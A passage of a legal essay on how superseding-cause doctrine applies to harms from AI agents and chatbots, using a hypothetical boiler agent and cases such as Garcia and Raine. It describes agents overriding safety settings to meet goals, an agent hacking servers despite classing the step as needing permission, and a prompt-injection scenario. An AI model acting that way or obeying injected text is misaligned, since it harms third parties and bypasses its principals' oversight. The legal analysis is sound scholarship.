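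| Does the force, or its result, look extraordinary in hindsight? | Could go either way, though a full log may make the choice look ordinary. |
| Did the force operate independently of the situation the negligence created, or was it a normal result of that situation? | Mostly against the developer. The agent acted only because the developer released it and others set it to work. |
| Did a third person's act, or failure to act, produce the force? | No, unless a court treats the agent as a person. |
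| Was that act a wrong for which the third person is liable to the victim? | No. The agent cannot be liable. |
| How culpable was the third person? | The law has no measure of an agent's culpability. |

The last three factors assume a human being, and they matter most when a stranger has done something seriously wrong. Without them, the developer has to rely mainly on the hindsight factor, which is much the same test as the "highly extraordinary" exception in § 435(2). The developer could ask the court to treat the agent as a third person, but the fifth factor would then count against the developer because no one else would be liable.

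The answer changes somewhat when two companies' agents deal with each other. If the boiler agent asks a heating contractor's agent whether 42°C is safe, and that agent wrongly says it is, the tenant may be able to sue the contractor, because the contractor deployed the second agent. A court can then weigh how careless the contractor's staff were. All six factors can be applied, although the later act that counts is what the staff did.

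### The single rule of § 34

Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) replaces the list with one sentence, which applies the risk rule whenever a force of nature or an independent act is also a factual cause of the harm. A court therefore need not decide whether an agent's choice is more like a force of nature or a human act.

The agent's autonomy therefore does not affect the result. If the deployer carelessly left the tank without a minimum temperature limit, it is liable whether an agent, a janitor or a faulty thermostat turned the temperature down.

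*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes Judge Richard Posner's explanation that a defendant cannot rely on superseding cause when its duty was to guard against the conduct that followed. A hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient is therefore liable for the suicide, and a zoo that lets a tiger escape is liable if the tiger mauls someone.

### An instrument, or behavior that nobody chose?

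Posner's tiger is a good short argument for treating an agent as an instrument. Customers buy an agent so that they don't have to specify each step. If the agent uses that discretion badly, the harm comes from the feature that the developer sold and the user wanted. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, add that the behavior that makes an agent look like an independent actor also depends on how its makers built it. They define intentionality as a pattern of behavior that includes purpose, foresight and commitment over time, and attribute these properties to design choices such as the system's architecture. On this view, the boiler agent's six weeks of persistence in cutting the bill resulted from its design.

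The comparison with the tiger is limited because tigers are known to be dangerous, while an agent that has run ten thousand buildings without incident is more like a guide dog that bites someone for the first time. If a plaintiff may define the risk as "the agent might use its discretion badly", every harm an agent causes falls within it, and proximate cause no longer limits liability. The plaintiff has to identify a narrower tendency that a careful developer would have guarded against, such as overriding safety settings to meet a target.

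The opposing argument is that nobody chose what the agent did. Its habits came from training, and the emails and web pages it read influenced its final choice. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a person who asks an AI system for a climate report. The system might shift the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation because of its assessment of newer scholarship. The person chose the topic but not the change of focus. Mukherjee and Chang think human and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them.

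A developer could argue that the agent's own decision excuses the developer from liability. According to Kowert, Matthew Scherer suggested in 2016 that courts might view a learning system's unforeseeable behavior as a superseding cause. Mukherjee and Chang would instead have tort law give up on tracing causes in such cases and use strict or no-fault liability.

The argument that nobody chose the harm is a weak defense in negligence, which doesn't require such a choice. Nobody at the café chose to break a customer's wrist, for example. The argument also undercuts the claim that the agent's decision broke the chain. If nobody chose 42°C, then no decision came between the developer and the tenant, and the product worked badly. If the agent did choose it, the choice was not made by a legal person. Either way, the court has to ask whether the developer should have expected this sort of failure.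 If the agent's behavior was truly novel, the developer can reasonably argue that the failure was unforeseeable, like the erupting bath in *Doughty*, without relying on any theory of machine autonomy.

### Kowert's middle position

In a *Texas Law Review* note, Kowert looked for a position between Scherer's suggestion and the view that developers should be fully liable for whatever their systems do. Kowert predicted that superseding cause would seldom excuse an AI developer completely. Instead, courts would apply the ordinary foreseeability test, and juries would reduce the developer's share of liability under comparative fault.

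The reason is partly historical. Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* explains that superseding cause developed when courts had no way to divide a loss. A minor wrongdoer had to pay for the whole loss or none of it, so judges who thought full liability unfair found that a later event had broken the chain of causation. A jury that can assign the minor wrongdoer 10% of the fault has much less need for the doctrine. Kowert also used *Derdiarian*, the case of the worker and the hot kettle, to argue that a developer would gain little by proving that it could not predict exactly how its software would react.

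An unlikely intervening event can still help a developer show that it took reasonable care. Kowert doubted this would work often, since after an accident a plaintiff's expert can nearly always point to a software change that would have prevented it.

The prediction about superseding cause has held up fairly well as an account of the doctrine, but it fits long-horizon agents imperfectly. All five of Kowert's opening examples involve a careless or malicious person. In one, a driver swerves at an autonomous car for fun. In another, a racist owner teaches a robot butler to distrust Black visitors, and it attacks a delivery driver. A jury can assign part of the fault to the person in each case, but when an agent goes wrong with no such person involved, the jury cannot assign any fault to the agent. The agent's choice may affect how the developer, deployer and user divide the loss, but it does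 not reduce the total they bear.

Kowert also expected software to keep learning after it was sold, beyond the developer's control. Most current agents run on models that stay fixed after release, and the buyer influences the agents mainly through instructions, tools and saved notes. The developer can therefore test the same model that it ships, which makes it harder to blame the buyer for what the model learned.

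### California's ban on the autonomy defense

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). This rule, enacted by AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026 as § 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It covers the developer, the deployer and the landlord.

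The legislature acted with little evidence that the defense had worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, gave no example of a defendant using it successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Canadian. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

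Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to a later analysis, *AB 316* (California Legislature, 2025), Senate floor amendments on September 2 clarified which defenses and evidence remained available. The enacted statute lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

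These exceptions let a defendant restate the forbidden argument in several ways. The developer may not argue that it is not liable because the agent turned down the tank on its own. But it may argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to touch that setting, or that the deployer is to blame for connecting the agent to the tank without a lower limit. If the facts allow, it may also argue that the tenant caught the disease somewhere else. Much of the evidence, including the log of the agent's choice, would be the same for each argument.

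One way to tell a permitted argument from a forbidden one is to imagine it being made about an ordinary machine. The maker of a faulty thermostat can argue that nobody could have known of the fault, or that the installer wired it badly, but not that the thermostat itself was responsible. An argument about an agent should likewise be allowed if it depends on what people knew or could have done, but not if it depends on the agent having made the decision.

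A developer's lawyer could argue superseding cause, claiming that the agent's choice was so extraordinary that it superseded the developer's carelessness. Whether the choice was extraordinary is a question of foreseeability, which the statute preserves, but the rest of the argument is very close to the defense it abolishes, that the agent acted independently. A court could sensibly admit the evidence of unpredictability while telling the jury that the agent's independence is not itself an excuse, although the statute does not expressly provide for this. A court should reject a request that the jury assign a percentage of fault to the agent, because an agent is not a legal entity and its share would reduce what the human defendants owe merely because a machine had acted.

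AB 316 therefore changes less than its wording might suggest. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls it narrow and notes that it does not create strict liability. One of the bill's supporters told the Senate committee that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The autonomy defense was already weak under § 442 and nearly irrelevant under § 34. The statute mostly spares plaintiffs from having to argue about it. This is perhaps most useful against deployers and users, because blaming the software sounds more plausible coming from a landlord than from the company that built it.

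### The phantom agent

A court could also treat the agent's conduct as the company's own. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's state of mind, since courts infer it from behavior and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think the law can likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

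They propose five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional, which Lee and colleagues summarize:

- **Autonomy and initiative**, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did. The landlord asked for savings and got a change to a safety setting.
- **Goal persistence**, or whether the system kept pursuing its objective despite obstacles. The boiler agent worked at the energy bill for six weeks.
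- **Inducement of reliance**, or whether its makers designed it to earn trust or emotional engagement. This matters more for a companion chatbot than for a boiler agent.
- **Opacity**, or whether anyone can explain or reconstruct the behavior. The log records what the agent did, but may not reveal why.
- **Deployment context**, including high-risk settings and vulnerable users. The building is full of elderly tenants.

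Under the framework, a large gap between the instruction and the result is a reason to treat the agent's conduct as intentional, even though the developer would cite the same gap as proof that the agent acted independently. If the court then attributes that conduct to the deployer, no outside act breaks the chain of causation.

Attribution is essential to this argument. A plaintiff who proved that the agent acted intentionally, but not whose act it was, could be worse off. Kowert notes that American courts for a time tended to treat any intentional wrong by a third party as a superseding cause, and the defendant could try to revive those cases. The five factors also don't identify which company should be responsible. Two of them, opacity and deployment context, have little to do with whether the agent acted purposefully and are better understood as policy reasons for making somebody pay.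 That is consistent with Gervais and Nay's view that intent is a tool for allocating blame. Lee and colleagues rightly warn lawyers that the factors are not yet a recognized legal test. Whether a business is liable for an agent as an employer is for an employee is a separate question.

### English law and the comparison with a child

English lawyers call a superseding cause a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest treatment of whether an AI system can supply one. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge. The taskforce published the final version on July 7, 2026. It does not bind courts, but English judges have few decided cases on AI to consult instead.

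The January draft recognized that the output of a large model does not fit the usual categories of intervening act, which are the acts of other people and natural events such as floods. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), but warned against treating a system's learning of new behavior as a novel kind of intervening act, since injured people might then have nobody to sue.

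The final statement largely avoids that result. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the reason is that it is not always clear that anyone else could be legally responsible for autonomous acts, even though their closeness in substance to human decisions might suggest a break in the chain. The taskforce is considerably more willing to find a break when a human criminal misuses the system.

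The result then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of act. *Hughes*, the case of the exploding paraffin lamp, supports a broad description such as "overriding a safety setting to save money". The developer of the boiler agent could probably have foreseen an act of that kind.

Law firms have read the statement in seemingly conflicting ways. According to Pinsent Masons, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports an acknowledgment that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both may be right, because a developer that sells a more autonomous agent has more reason to expect it to act without supervision, but any particular act is harder to predict, and carelessness may be harder to prove. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, noted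 in the Law Gazette that harm can follow even when the decision to deploy an AI was reasonable. A negligence claim then fails because nobody was careless, even if the chain of causation is intact.

The statement also compares an AI system to a child. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that courts usually do not treat a child's limited autonomy as breaking the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. For example, an adult who leaves matches with a six-year-old can still be liable if the child starts a fire.

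The comparison to a child works well for an agent that blunders, but less well for one that knows more about Legionella than the landlord does. Courts treat children more like adults as they get older, and a defendant might argue that a highly capable agent should be treated the same way. But an older child is a person who can be at fault and be sued by the victim. Greater capability doesn't make either true of an agent, so it is a poor reason to relieve the companies that released and deployed the agent of liability.

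## Does a later misuse, attack or lapse in supervision relieve the developer?

A person who acts after the developer is a better candidate for a superseding cause than the agent is, but American courts still seldom excuse an earlier wrongdoer merely because somebody later was careless. They are readier to do so when the later act was a deliberate wrong, unless the danger of that wrong was the reason to take care. A careless developer therefore usually remains liable when a customer fails to supervise an agent, but it has a real defense when a customer uses the agent to commit a crime. (A developer that took reasonable care doesn't need the defense, because it was never negligent.)

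### Crimes and other deliberate wrongs

Section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts treats a third person's crime or intentional tort as a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave that person the opportunity. The exception is for a defendant who realized, or should have realized, that it might be creating such an opportunity and that someone might take it. The usual reason for the general rule, given by a court quoted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, is that people may ordinarily assume that others will obey the law. If a builder leaves a loose brick on a garden wall and a passer-by throws it at an enemy, the builder is probably not liable.

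Under Section 449, a third person's act does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. This applies whether the act is innocent, careless or criminal. For example, a hotel clerk who hands a guest's room key to a stranger is negligent because the stranger might be a thief, so a theft by the stranger does not relieve the clerk of liability.

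A plaintiff will therefore try to describe the developer's carelessness as a failure to guard against the crime. If the court accepts that description, the superseding-cause defense fails under § 449, and the main dispute is over breach, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have guarded against this kind of criminal.

### A user who directs the agent to do harm

Suppose the landlord tells the boiler agent to keep a rent-controlled tenant's flat at 8°C all January to make her move out. The agent complies, and she is hospitalized with hypothermia. The landlord is plainly liable. The developer will argue under § 448 that the landlord's deliberate wrong was a superseding cause.

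The argument is weak on these facts. Some landlords do try to force tenants out, and anyone who builds an agent to run apartment buildings should know it. The landlord also made the purpose of the instruction clear, so refusing would have been easy. If a careful developer would have made the agent refuse, the landlord's conduct is the hazard that § 449 describes. But if the landlord had lied and told the agent that the flat was empty for renovation, a carefully built agent might well have complied. The tenant's claim against the developer would then probably fail because the developer was not careless.

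Developers commonly train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a plaintiff can use this training as evidence that the developer expected them. But it is poor evidence of carelessness, because the training is itself a precaution. Internal records showing that the model often failed to refuse such requests would be much more damaging to the developer.

A user who asks for something lawful has not misused the agent merely because the result is bad. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Because the user committed no deliberate wrong, the developer would have to blame the agent's own choice, which is a weak excuse.

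Developers that run models on their own servers also keep a kind of control that a toolmaker loses when it sells the tool. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman who sued feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on the day it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused the company of refusing to act for months. The ruling did not concern causation, but the disputed dates would matter a great deal under § 449, because a company that has received a credible warning about a particular user can no longer assume that he will obey the law.

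### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts hostile instructions into a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. The boiler agent compares energy tariffs online, so it reads text by strangers all the time. Suppose a vandal's text gets it to switch off the building's frost protection, and a pipe bursts and floods a tenant's flat.

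The vandal's act is an intentional wrong, which would ordinarily relieve the developer of liability under § 448. But the section's exception for foreseeable wrongs will usually apply. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022, and developers now warn their own customers about it. The likelihood of such attacks is also largely why it is careless to let an agent act on whatever it reads, so § 449 supports holding the developer liable too. The rule matters in practice because the tenant will probably never find the vandal.

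The developer's carelessness is harder to prove, because no known defense stops every attack, so a successful attack does not show that the developer did anything wrong. The tenant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, such as requiring a person to confirm any change to a safety setting. The deployer may also have been careless by having one agent both read the open web and control the boilers, and a court could hold both companies liable.

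Whether an attack is new should make little difference. Under *Hughes*, the case of the exploding paraffin lamp, a defendant is not excused because a known source of danger behaved unpredictably. A developer that left out an obvious safeguard is in much the same position whether the attacker hid the text in a web page or somewhere nobody had thought of. The developer has a better argument if the safeguard would not have stopped the new attack, because then its carelessness did not cause the harm.

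### Careless third parties and *Derdiarian*

Under § 447, a third person's carelessness is not a superseding cause if (1) the defendant should have realized that someone might act that way, (2) a reasonable person who knew the situation at the time of the act would not have found it highly extraordinary, or (3) the act was a normal consequence of the situation the defendant created and was not done in an extraordinarily negligent way. An ordinary mistake usually meets at least one of these conditions.

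The standard illustration is *Derdiarian*, in which a car struck a worker and hot liquid from a kettle burned him. Felix Contracting was installing a gas main under a street in Mount Vernon, New York, and had protected the side of the excavation facing oncoming traffic with a single wooden barricade. Derdiarian, who worked for a subcontractor, testified that he had asked to set up his kettle away from that side and that Felix's foreman had refused. A traffic-safety expert testified that the usual practice was to block the whole width with a truck, heavy equipment or a pile of dirt, and to post two flagmen instead of one. The driver, James Dickens, had epilepsy and had failed to take his medication on time.

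Felix argued that Dickens's negligence had broken the causal chain. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed, because a careless driver entering the site was a main danger of leaving it unprotected. The court held that an intervening act cannot be a superseding cause when the risk of that act is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". This applied even though Dickens's mistake was missing his medication rather than driving badly.

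The court contrasted this with its earlier decision in *Ventricelli*, where a rental company that had supplied a car with a defective trunk lid was not liable when another driver negligently hit the customer, who had stopped to fix it. In both cases a careless driver hit a man on a street, but keeping cars out is the purpose of a barricade and not of a trunk lid. The court described events like the collision in *Ventricelli* as operating on the original negligence but not flowing from it. The New York Court of Appeals used the same words in 2006 to dismiss an injury claim because a third party had supplied an ill-fitting replacement wheelchair.

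If an agent locks up the heating controls and a van hits the technician walking over to reset them, the developer is not liable for the technician's injuries under *Ventricelli*. If the tenants freeze because the technician is slow to arrive, the developer is much closer to Felix's position.

### Ignored warnings, broad permissions and missing approvals

Suppose the developer's manual tells deployers not to let the agent adjust hot-water temperatures unsupervised, and the property-software company lets it do so anyway. The company is careless, but that alone does not make its conduct highly extraordinary, since customers often skim manuals. Under American product law, a warning also generally does not excuse a maker from removing a danger through design when it reasonably can. A developer that could have built in a minimum temperature of 60°C therefore cannot rely entirely on the manual's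 warning.

A clear warning still helps the developer, because it may show that the developer took reasonable care and it makes the deployer more blameworthy. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. He thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable in such a case, and that a user's accountability should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. A software company that has managed boilers for years can understand a warning about water temperatures better than a landlord with one building. Even when the deployer is liable, though, the developer can be liable too.

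Excessive permissions are often a normal consequence of how the developer designed the setup process. If the installation screen offers full access with one click but limited access only through forty menus, many deployers will grant full access. The developer would have a stronger defense if the agent started with access only to tariffs and schedules, and the deployer had to give a reason before connecting it to the tank.

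Many agents can pause before an action and wait for a person to approve it, which raises a similar problem. A supervisor who has approved 300 harmless requests to read a file is likely to start approving without looking, or to turn the requests off. A developer that knows this cannot easily call such a lapse extraordinary. It can reduce the problem by having the agent ask only about actions that could do real damage, which also makes ignoring a request more extraordinary.

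### When the duty shifts to someone else

A lapse in supervision may be a failure to act, as when the deployer's night supervisor sees the tank at 42°C and does nothing. Under section 452, a third person's failure to prevent harm is ordinarily not a superseding cause. Such a failure doesn't change the fact that the defendant created the danger.

Subsection (2) makes an exception where the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third person "because of lapse of time or otherwise". Courts consider how serious the danger is, what the third person knows, how likely that person is to act, and how the parties are related. In *Balido v. Improved Machinery* (1972), the maker of an industrial press had warned a later owner that the machine lacked safety devices and offered to supply them. The owner did nothing, and the press crushed a worker's hand. A California appeal court still thought a jury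 should decide whether the owner's inaction excused the manufacturer.

Suppose a developer discovers that its agent sometimes lowers tank temperatures. It sends the deployer a fix that takes ten minutes to install and gets a written promise to install it, but the deployer leaves it uninstalled for eight months. The developer would have a good case that responsibility for preventing the harm had shifted to the deployer. Its case would be weaker if it ran the agent on its own servers and could have installed the fix itself. A developer that hosts its agent has more ways to prevent harm, so it can less often argue that prevention had become someone else's responsibility.

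### Misuse and alteration in product liability

In product cases, these questions arise as the defenses of misuse and alteration. The Second Restatement imposes strict liability only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Most states also reduce or bar recovery when the buyer used the product in a way the maker could not have foreseen. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that the misuse or modification was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm.

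New York law is more favorable to manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine to suit its production process, and a young operator's hand went through the hole. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even though it knew how the factory altered its machines. The decision is consistent with *Derdiarian*, decided the same year, because Reed-Prentice had sold a machine with a sound gate, whereas Felix had left a site unsafe.

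Two later New York cases narrow the defense. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard go forward because the manufacturer might have designed the forklift to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of a foreseeable alteration even if it has no duty to make the alteration impossible.

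For an agent, the result could depend on how the deployer removed the approval step. A deployer that rewrites the scaffold to bypass approvals resembles the factory that cut the hole. A deployer that selects "don't ask again" in the developer's settings menu is closer to the forklift owner, because the developer built the product to run without approvals.

### Modified open-weight models

The hardest cases of alteration involve open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Someone with modest skill can train away much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a stranger does this and builds an agent that harasses people until one of them is hurt. The developer did not know the stranger, cannot take the model back, and cannot see how anyone uses it.

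The developer would have a strong defense under *Robinson* if the model was reasonably safe when released. Its defense would be weaker under California's instruction, because people remove safety training so often that another removal would not be extraordinary. *Liriano* would add little, since a warning would not stop someone who removes the safeguard on purpose.

Even in California, the victim has to show that the design was defective or the developer was careless. The main precautions are ones the developer must take before release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data or not publishing the weights. A negligence claim may therefore amount to an argument that the developer should never have published the model, and a court would have to weigh the harm against the model's usefulness to other people. That argument might succeed for a model that many people could use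 to do serious damage, but it probably wouldn't for an ordinary one.

In its 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the plaintiff's argument that Google was liable as the maker of a component in another company's chatbot. The court thought the claim would fail if the chatbot merely used technology similar to something Google had made public. It let the claim continue because she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services, and had taken a substantial part in building its models into the product. A developer that publishes weights falls between these two situations, because it has supplied the component itself rather than just a published idea, but may have played no part in what others built.

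### *Garcia*: what the court decided

*Garcia* is the best-known American ruling on harm from a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, mainly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied most of the motions to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she decided only which claims could continue.

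The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida recognizes such a duty for hospitals and others who take custody of a person, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but cited no authority. Conway found a duty on a different ground, a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control it. The complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew the risks before they released the app.

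Conway also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, and not for claims about the ideas and expressions in it. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, so she did not dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

The order discusses proximate cause only for the failure-to-warn claim. Under the Florida cases it cites, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warning label cannot win such a claim, presumably because she would not have read a better label either. Garcia avoided this problem by alleging that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The same rule could hurt a tenant whose claim relies on a gap in the developer's manual if the deployer never opened the manual.

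Whether the suicide was itself a superseding cause remained undecided. At trial, the defendants could also have pointed out that Sewell's therapist, who did not know about the app, had blamed social media for his troubles, but under § 452 the therapist's failure to prevent the harm would ordinarily not excuse them.

A filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle the case before trial. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The settlement left untested Goldman's warning, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character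 AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like the one in this case might give plaintiffs false hope.

### *Raine* and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025 over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT at length about suicide. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's own misuse and unauthorized use of ChatGPT. Under California's jury instruction, that defense requires OpenAI to prove that his use was highly extraordinary. That would be hard to prove for a product with so many users, some of whom are bound to be in distress. OpenAI has other defenses, including that the death had other causes.

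American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because it was a deliberate act. One important exception comes from *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeal decision. A negligent defendant may be liable if it caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have held back. This test fits a car crash that leaves someone mentally ill better than a chatbot that allegedly worsened an existing illness over several months. Under § 449, a court would instead ask whether the danger of suicide was a reason to design the product differently, which seems the better question when a company has already built safeguards against self-harm.

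The court rulings so far in 2026 have mostly concerned where and when to hear these cases. In January a San Francisco judge coordinated a group of them, including *Raine*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12. The order, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused challenges to the complaints, which might have led to a first ruling on superseding cause. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that eight state attorneys general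 and five more private plaintiffs filed complaints in one week that October.

Two lawsuits would test both kinds of intervening act on nearly the same facts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case, brought for Soelberg's estate, is about his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to defer to the state court. He refused in April because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

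The intervening act in the death of Adams, Soelberg's mother, is a third person's crime, which points to § 448, while in Soelberg's death it is his own suicide, which points to *Tate*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a mentally unwell man, and if a jury believes this, both acts look less like free choices and more like results of the defect. Adams's side also has a simpler claim to sympathy, since she apparently had no part in the conversations.

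OpenAI's position is stronger in the lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. This is essentially the defense that § 448 allows. The result should depend on what the gunman typed. The defense is good if he asked ordinary questions about guns and opening hours, but a stated plan to kill people would have given OpenAI notice. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has also had to answer a First Amendment defense.

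O'Brien (2026) describes a suit against Google in which the chatbot's alleged role is much closer to the start of the violence. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini guided his son, who later killed himself, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. If that is true, Google can hardly argue that the violent plan was an outsider's independent idea. But these are allegations, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) is probably right that such negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

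### From a chatbot to an agent that acts

In the chatbot cases, the harm always comes through a person who reads the output, decides what to do and does it. When the boiler agent lowers the tank temperature, no human choice comes between its action and the growth of bacteria. A ruling that a user's suicide or crime excuses a chatbot developer would therefore have little bearing on an agent that makes a mistake on its own. It would matter more where a user deliberately directs an agent to do harm. Even then, the agent itself carries out the harmful act, so its developer has had a chance to stop it that a chatbot's developer often lacks.

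The speech defenses also apply poorly to agents. A command that changes a thermostat expresses no idea, so a court can treat it as the operation of a product without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. A court would face that question again if an agent emailed a false accusation to a tenant's employer.

Plaintiffs may find it harder to prove notice against the developer of an agent than against the developer of a chatbot. A chatbot user may reveal his state of mind over thousands of messages, which the company could have read or scanned. The tenant with Legionnaires' disease never wrote to the agent, and the agent's developer may not know that she exists. Her lawyers would have to rely on what the developer knew about agents and boilers in general.

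OpenAI and Character.AI each built a chatbot and offered it directly to the public, so these lawsuits seldom test whether a separate deployer's carelessness relieves a developer. *Derdiarian* and *Benavides v. Tesla* are more useful on that point. In *Benavides*, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash even though the driver had taken his eyes off the road while using the company's Autopilot system.

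## When do the user and the deployer answer for what the agent did?

A user or deployer can be liable in two ways for harm an agent causes. If it was careless, proximate cause limits its liability, mainly to harms it could have foreseen. It may also be vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee, even if it could not have foreseen the particular act. Current American and English law does not treat software as an employee or a legal agent, so most claims against users and deployers depend on their own carelessness.

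### A class booking that ended in a hack

The main example in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts with a lawful instruction. Alice uses an agent as a personal assistant. It can open an online document containing her phone number and credit card details, and she has told it to ask her before taking any high-impact step. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The company hosting the document is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks its servers to get her details. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the hack as a step that needed permission, but justified going ahead on the grounds that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

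Alice asked for nothing unlawful. That would usually protect her in criminal law, where most serious offenses require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, warns that nobody may be responsible when an agent commits a crime in pursuit of a legal objective. Negligence does not require a guilty mind, so the hosting company can still argue that Alice was careless. (In the United States it might lose anyway, because it suffered only financial loss.)

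### Careless delegation

Gabison and Xian describe two ways that someone who delegates work can be careless. Negligent selection is choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision is failing to monitor or control it reasonably. If the agent picks other agents for parts of the job, they think a claim about that choice fits negligent supervision better. A user can also give careless instructions or too much access. The landlord whose agent turned the hot-water tank down to 42°C might have been careless by choosing an agent made for office calendars, telling it to save energy "at any cost", giving it every boiler control, or ignoring two weeks of complaints about lukewarm water.

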